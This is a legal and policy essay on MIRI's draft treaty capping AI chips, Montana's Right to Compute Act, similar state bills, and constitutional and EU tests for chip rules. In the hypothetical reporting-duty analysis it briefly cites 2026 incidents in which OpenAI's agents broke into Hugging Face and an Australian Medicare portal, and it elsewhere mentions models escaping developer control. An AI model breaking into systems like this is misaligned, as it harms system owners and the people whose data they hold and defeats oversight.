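Any treaty of this kind could lose its purpose if one country stayed out and built superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about anyone else, the next country would probably take a couple of years to reach today's frontier.

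MIRI replies that a coalition could succeed without every country, because its members would control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Under the draft, members would by default refuse to sell chips to non-members. Before leaving, a country would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a data centre whose owner was trying to build superintelligence.

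This is convincing for large projects, given how few companies make the equipment. But the authors acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. A government that already had enough chips might do the same, and an attack on a nuclear-armed country could start the kind of war that the calculation above has to count as a harm. A cap on private owners wouldn't prevent this, and if the treaty failed because a government built a secret data centre, a laboratory in Ohio would have given up its 32 chips without any benefit.

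### Power and surveillance at home

MIRI admits that its draft treaty creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, since governments would track researchers, monitor training and gather chips into a few places. It argues that the present course is worse, because if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners, one to ten people might end up controlling the most powerful technology in the world. To limit abuse by governments within their own countries, it suggests narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control.

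That is a good reply to somebody who wants no limits at all, but it compares the treaty only with an unrestrained race. A limit of 1,000 chips would also restrain the companies most likely to win that race. The treaty would concentrate power too, because the American and Chinese governments could amend it without anyone else's consent, and its training limits would favour existing AI companies over newcomers, as the pause in the American bill would.

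Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) defends a different proposal, Plan A, against similar charges. Its author, the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander, compares chip rules with American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies have to register and accept inspections, which is a nuisance for them but hasn't turned the country into a police state. Plan A likewise puts most of its duties on chip factories, data centres and large buyers.

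The comparison works for Google's data centres but much less well for the MIRI limit, which restricts what people may keep in an office or a garage and so is closer to a ban on possession than to a rule for pharmacies. Alexander himself distinguishes the direct harms of a ban from the harms of enforcing it, and gives the example of cocaine, where enforcement led to no-knock raids and street searches. One reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that AI chips, unlike enriched uranium, are only "somewhat optimized versions of things billions of consumers already own".

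Police would rarely have reason to search a home for 17 H100s, because so few individuals can afford them. Looking for people with 48 gaming cards, or three Mac Studios, would produce many more suspects, almost all of them harmless. The coalition could keep the 16-chip limit but apply it only to data-centre chips, and use sales records to find large buyers. Some owners of gaming cards would then escape the rules, but officials would have far less reason to enter people's homes.

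## Montana's Right to Compute Act and constitutional limits

Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires governments to justify restrictions on private computing. Governor Greg Gianforte signed it that April, making Montana the first state to pass such a law. If a Montana county adopted the treaty's limit of 16 chips, someone who owned 17 could challenge the limit under the act.

### What the Act protects

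The Act protects people's ability to own and use "computational resources" for lawful purposes. That term covers any tool or system, digital or analogue, that helps to process, store, send or use information, including hardware, software, algorithms, sensors, networks and encryption. The Act therefore gives the same protection to a spreadsheet, a gaming graphics card and a data centre with 100,000 H100s.

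The Act requires any restriction to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This wording follows strict scrutiny, the test American courts apply to laws that punish speech for its content. The government has to prove that its aim is of the highest importance and that the rule restricts no more than the aim requires. Under the Act's definition, an interest isn't compelling if officials could achieve it by less restrictive means.

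The Act gives four examples of compelling interests:

- making sure that critical infrastructure under AI control has a risk management policy;
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public;
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content;
- preventing nuisances, in the common-law sense, that data-centre buildings create.

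None of these covers a model that escapes its developer's control or helps somebody make a weapon, but the list is open-ended. The preamble also acknowledges that industry leaders fear some uses of powerful computing could endanger public health and safety. A lawyer defending a safety rule would quote that passage.

The Act's only new duty is that anyone who runs critical infrastructure with AI must write a risk management policy after deploying the system. The policy must take a recognised standard into account. Legislators considered requiring a way to shut the system down but dropped the idea. The Mackinac Center (2026), a Michigan think tank that favours such laws, still describes a shutdown mechanism as part of Montana's law.

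### Limits of the Act

The Act applies to all state and local government, including counties and cities. It does not and could not displace federal law, since the US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme. BIS's chip controls apply in Montana as they do elsewhere, and a federal statute carrying out the 16-chip treaty would too.

The phrase "lawful purposes" is partly circular, because legislatures decide what is lawful. If Montana made it a crime to own 17 H100s, a prosecutor could argue that the owner no longer had a lawful purpose. A court would probably reject that argument, because under it the Act would never protect anyone from a ban. "Purpose" more sensibly refers to what the computing is for, such as designing a bridge or committing fraud.

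The wording also leaves some doubt about which restrictions must meet the test. The Montana Legislature's *Right to compute* (2025), the central provision as codified, describes restrictions on computing and adds "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". That clause could mean that every such restriction infringes those rights, or that a challenger must first show an infringement, which would exclude many minor rules.

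The Act's biggest limit is that it is an ordinary statute, so it restrains cities and agencies much more firmly than the legislature. A later legislature can repeal it or pass a conflicting law, and courts usually follow the newer and more specific of two statutes. The Act says that the right to compute is already part of the Montana constitution's guarantees of property and free expression, but judges decide what the constitution means. In 2012 the Montana Supreme Court refused to treat access to medical marijuana as a fundamental right and applied a lenient test to limits on its sale. It could treat access to computing power the same way.

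The Act also doesn't specify how an owner can enforce the right. The Montana Legislature's *Suit to invalidate state agency action* (2025), from the same chapter of the code, lets property owners sue when an agency skips a required assessment of how its action affects private property, but it doesn't mention the right to compute. An owner would more likely ask a court for a general declaration that the challenged rule is invalid.

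### The model bill and three other states

Montana's law came before the nearly identical model bill that news reports often link it to. The model belongs to the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative organisation of state legislators that drafts laws for its members to introduce, and ALEC has since spread the idea. The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025) dates ALEC's adoption of the model to 11 August 2025, four months after Gianforte signed the Act. Morabito (2026), in ALEC's *State AI Policy Toolkit*, says Montana's law helped inspire the model.

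New Hampshire came closest to following Montana. House Bill 1124 won a House committee's support by 15 votes to none and passed the House on 11 March 2026. According to Business NH Magazine's *‘Right to Compute’ Bill Passes House While Proposed Data Center Precautions Flop*, its sponsor, Keith Ammon, compared logic gates, the basic switches of a computer, to the letters of the alphabet, which people may combine as they like. The Senate sent the bill to interim study on 14 May, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026). This stopped it for the session, and supporters will need a new bill. The House had earlier rejected a proposal to put the right into the state constitution, which would have prevented a later legislature from repealing it by ordinary statute.

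The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* is more explicit about whom it restrains, binding local governments and state agencies but exempting the legislature. It also drops the words "demonstrably necessary", which makes it slightly easier on regulators. The bill is evidently based on Montana's text or ALEC's, because it repeats a reference to an international standard numbered "4200", apparently a slip for ISO/IEC 42001. A House committee approved an amended version on 10 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392* shows no later vote by the full House, and the bill will lapse at the end of December unless both chambers pass it.

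South Carolina's bill made less progress. Legislators sent it to the House Committee on Labor, Commerce and Industry in January 2026, and in June LegiPlex's *South Carolina House Bill H4657* (2026) still listed it as introduced. The sponsors will have to file it again for the next legislature. The Local Solutions Support Center's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026) lists a similar bill in Virginia.

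### Tests that courts apply

The US Constitution also restrains the federal government, which Montana's Act cannot do. How much the Constitution protects an owner of chips depends largely on which legal test a court applies.

| Test | Typical use | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | Ordinary business regulation | The challenger must show that the rule has no reasonable link to a legitimate aim |
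| Intermediate scrutiny | Rules on conduct that also burden speech | The government must show an important aim and a burden on speech not much greater than the aim needs |
| Strict scrutiny | Laws that punish speech for its content | The government must show a compelling aim and a narrowly tailored rule |
| Montana's Act | State and local restrictions on lawful computing | Much the same as strict scrutiny |
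| EU proportionality | Limits on rights in the EU Charter | The rule must suit a public aim, go no further than necessary and impose a proportionate burden |

### Code as speech

The leading First Amendment cases on free speech and computer code come from the encryption disputes of the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but federal export rules required him to get a licence first. A district court held in 1996 that his source code was speech, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Montana, agreed in 1999. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the court could do so. The case is therefore not binding precedent (Mark and Scher, 2025, *Governing AI R&D*).

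Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, won a more durable ruling. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court added that code also makes machines do things, and that the government may regulate this function under intermediate scrutiny. That test comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest, because the government had a practical reason to keep draft cards intact that was unrelated to his message.

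A cap on chips has even less to do with speech than the encryption rules did. Mark and Scher place hardware entirely outside the First Amendment. Scher has a stake in that conclusion because he also co-wrote the treaty with the 16-chip limit, but most courts would probably agree that buying a processor expresses nothing.

Scientific American's opinion article *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?* makes the opposing argument that a cap on AI computation would limit the production of prose, images, music and video. Protecting the tools of expression has some precedent. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. But that tax singled out the press, while a chip limit would apply equally to novelists, banks and weather forecasters. Courts would therefore probably apply intermediate scrutiny at most.

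The argument would be stronger if courts treated a model's output as protected speech, but whether it is protected is still in dispute. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that words do not stop being speech because a model produced them. Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, disagrees and warns that effective safety laws have to limit what models can produce. According to the law firm Mintz (2025), the judge in a case against the chatbot company Character.AI doubted, in an early ruling, that the chatbot's output expressed any human's choice.

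Rules on training and research raise harder constitutional questions than rules on chips. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They expect courts to accept a licence requirement for releasing models if it comes with proper procedures. A ban on publishing AI research would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The treaty's limits on research are therefore more vulnerable in an American court than its limit on chips, although the chip limit soon becomes useless without them.

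Reporting requirements compel developers to speak, which can also violate the First Amendment. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. Requiring a developer to report that a training run used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP is much safer legally, because the report states a fact and takes no position on a controversial subject. Requiring an essay on the model's dangers would be closer to the California case.

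### Property, searches and federal power

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. In a 2015 case about raisins, the Supreme Court confirmed that this requirement covers movable goods as well as land. If officials seized an engineering firm's 32 H100s for a public research centre, the government would have to pay for them.

A ban on possession is different, because the government doesn't acquire anything. In 2020 a federal appeals court rejected Maryland gun owners' claim for compensation after the state banned devices that make a rifle fire faster. Courts can still award compensation when a regulation goes too far, after weighing the owner's loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected when buying, and the character of the rule. A firm that could sell its chips in another state for nearly what it paid would have a weak claim,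 but the claim would be stronger if every state banned the chips at once and the price collapsed. American law therefore guarantees owners less than Nozick's principle of compensation would.

The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, restricts how officials could find the chips. They generally need a warrant to enter a home. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that police also conducted a search when they pointed a thermal camera at a house to detect the heat of lamps for growing marijuana. The same rule would apply to police looking for the heat of 48 gaming cards.

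Business records have less protection. Under a 1976 decision about bank records, people usually lose their Fourth Amendment claim to information they have given to a company, although the Supreme Court made an exception in 2018 for detailed records of a phone's location. A cloud company can object on its own behalf. In 2015 the Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to contest the demand before facing a penalty. Mill's register of poison sales would be lawful, but police might have to give the chemist time to challenge a demand in court. A law requiring cloud companies to show their customer lists should give them the same chance.

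Congress could readily limit AI chips under its power to regulate trade with foreign countries and between states, which covers export controls and nearly every sale of an H100. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court let Congress forbid even marijuana that people grew at home for their own medical use, because exempting it could undermine control of the national market. The same reasoning would support a federal ban on possessing chips. Montana couldn't block such a ban, but it could refuse to help enforce it, because Congress can't order state officials to enforce federal law.

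President Trump's December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court for interfering with interstate commerce or conflicting with federal law. A Montana agency that wrote an AI safety rule might have to defend it against a federal lawsuit as well as a challenge under the state's own Act.

### Proportionality in the European Union

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property and the freedom to conduct a business. Any limit on either right must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, and be suitable, necessary and proportionate to a genuine public aim. When a government deprives someone of property, it must also pay fair compensation in good time.

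The questions resemble Montana's, but European judges apply them less strictly. The EU legislature has wide discretion in complex technical matters, and courts usually overturn a measure only when it is manifestly inappropriate. In 2019 the Court of Justice upheld tighter limits on semi-automatic firearms over the Czech Republic's objections.

Montana and the EU also treat uncertainty differently. In 1998 the EU banned an antibiotic from animal feed because it might make bacteria resistant to medicines for people. The manufacturer, Pfizer, objected that nobody had proved this. The EU's lower court ruled in 2002 that EU institutions could act before the science was settled, as long as the risk was more than hypothetical. The word "demonstrably" in Montana's act gives judges a reason to ask for stronger evidence. The European approach is better for dangers that might be irreversible, but it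 relies heavily on officials to judge which fears have enough evidence behind them.

### Two hypothetical rules in Montana

Suppose a Montana agency with the necessary powers issues two rules. One requires developers to report any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. The other forbids anyone from owning more than 16 H100s.

**The reporting duty.** A court would take the Act's requirements in order.

1. *Does the rule restrict computing?* The developer can train whatever it likes as long as it files a report. The agency would say that the case ends here. But the Act's definition of government action includes a "condition", and a judge might see the report as a condition of using the chips.
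2. *Is the purpose lawful?* Yes, since nothing in Montana forbids training a large model.
3. *Is there a compelling interest?* The agency would say that it needs warning of models that could cause serious harm. Its best evidence would be the incidents of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian Medicare portal. It would also need experts to explain why larger training runs could lead to worse.
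4. *Is the rule demonstrably necessary?* This is the agency's weak point. Large developers already publish plans and report incidents under California's SB 53, so a challenger would ask what Montana learns from another report. The agency should be able to name the missing information and what it would do with it. It could also accept a copy of any filing that contains the same facts.
5. *Is it narrowly tailored?* A run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $200 million in rent. BIS estimated about 330 hours of reporting work a year for each company under its 2024 draft. At an assumed $150 an hour that is about $50,000, or 0.025% of the rent. A challenger could point out that DeepSeek-R1 would escape the duty, but a court would hardly strike down a rule for burdening too few people when a broader one would burden thousands.

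The reporting duty would probably survive, because it doesn't restrict computing or because the burden is so small. A court that took "demonstrably necessary" literally could still reject it if Montana had no plan for using the reports.

The agency can't avoid the test for the ownership ban, because the rule forbids possession outright. If the danger is real, preventing a catastrophe is plainly an interest of the highest order. The agency would have more difficulty showing that banning 17 chips in Montana helps prevent one.

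Seventeen H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the treaty's threshold for banning training runs, in about four years and eight months, compared with five years for 16. The agency would have to show that clusters not far above the limit can produce a dangerous model, either by testing actual models or by giving solid evidence that training methods will soon make it possible. Since any numerical limit is somewhat arbitrary, the agency would have to defend the general range but not the exact choice of 16 chips over 17.

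Even good evidence of danger might not be enough to justify the rule, because a ban in one state prevents little. The owner could move the chips to Idaho, or rent 17 H100s in Texas for about $48 an hour and control them from Montana. A national or international limit would be easier to justify on this point.

The ban would also be hard to defend as narrowly tailored, because it would close every AI data centre in the state and take chips from everyone, including hospitals and universities. The treaty itself lets owners keep larger clusters in monitored buildings, and a challenger would cite this as proof that a less restrictive rule exists. Registration is another alternative, and the agency would need evidence that neither monitoring nor registration would work.

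The ban would very likely fail in court, though a judge might uphold it after a disaster or if there were strong evidence that one was close. Courts have allowed emergency restrictions before. In May 2020 the US Supreme Court left California's pandemic limits on church attendance in place, but that November it blocked stricter limits in New York that treated churches more harshly than some shops.

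The result could also change if the legislature passed the ban itself. The newer statute would override the Act, and the owner would have to rely on the state and federal constitutions. In *Planned Parenthood v. State* (2024), a privacy case, the Montana Supreme Court first presumed that the statute was valid, but required the state to justify it because it restricted a fundamental right. If the court didn't regard owning chips as a fundamental right, the state would need only a reasonable argument for the ban.

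### The case for a right to compute

Supporters think the burden of proof belongs with the government because computers serve almost every lawful activity. In the James Madison Institute's journal, Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology, compares the computer to the abacus and slide rule as an aid to human thought. He wants the law to punish fraud or harassment and leave the general-purpose tool alone. *Jake Morabito Testimony in New Hampshire* makes a similar argument and denies that a right-to-compute law gives bad actors a "blank check".

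Barkley and Chinault, in *Right to Compute Explained*, give the example of a family who need special approval for a powerful home server. They say SB 1047 moved in this direction, but concede that it was meant for the largest developers. The example is far-fetched as a description of SB 1047, since a server with eight H100s would need about 1,000 years to reach the bill's threshold. It is more reasonable as a warning about later proposals, because the treaty's memory limit might cover three Mac Studios.

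Supporters also say that a clear right attracts investment, because a start-up can build without fear that the state will later ban its tools. The Act offers less certainty than that, since the legislature can amend or repeal it and it doesn't bind Congress. But it protects a firm from sudden decisions by a city council or a state agency.

This case is strongest against bans and licences. Mill would have accepted much of it, although he approved of a register for poison sales. Read strictly, the Montana Act could require officials to prove the need for even a chip rule as light as that register.

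### The case against it

Critics say right-to-compute laws mainly benefit companies with large data centres. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports the concern that these laws limit what states and cities can do about AI projects. In 2025, local opposition blocked or delayed data-centre development worth an estimated $156 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (2026).

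Courts normally give local governments wide freedom over land use, but under Montana's Act a company could argue that a county's temporary ban on data centres restricts computing and so has to pass the strict test. The county could rely on the Act's exception for nuisances if the problem was noise or fumes. It would have more trouble if residents were worried about electricity bills, which the common law of nuisance doesn't ordinarily cover. Its best argument would be that a rule for all large buildings, or for all heavy users of power, isn't a restriction on computing. That argument would be weaker for a ban that named data centres.

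By comparison, the Act gives hobbyists very little today. Nobody in Montana is trying to take away their gaming cards, and a person with two of them is less likely to sue the state than Meta or Microsoft is. The critics are therefore right about who gains in the short run, but the protection for individuals would matter if a state or city ever copied the treaty's limit.

They also complain that the test delays safety rules. A judge can suspend a rule while a lawsuit goes on, and a case with appeals can take years. Training methods improve so fast that a threshold could be out of date before a court let officials apply it. A small county might also drop its rule after one letter from a large company's lawyers.

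Supporters answer that officials can still act whenever they have good evidence. That is a fair reply for deepfakes and fraud, which already have victims, but it is much less reassuring for a catastrophe, because the clearest evidence would come from the disaster the rule was meant to prevent. Montana's legislature could reduce this problem and keep the Act by exempting reporting requirements and identity checks from the strict test and adding catastrophic harm to the list of compelling interests. Officials would still have to prove that a ban on owning chips was necessary.
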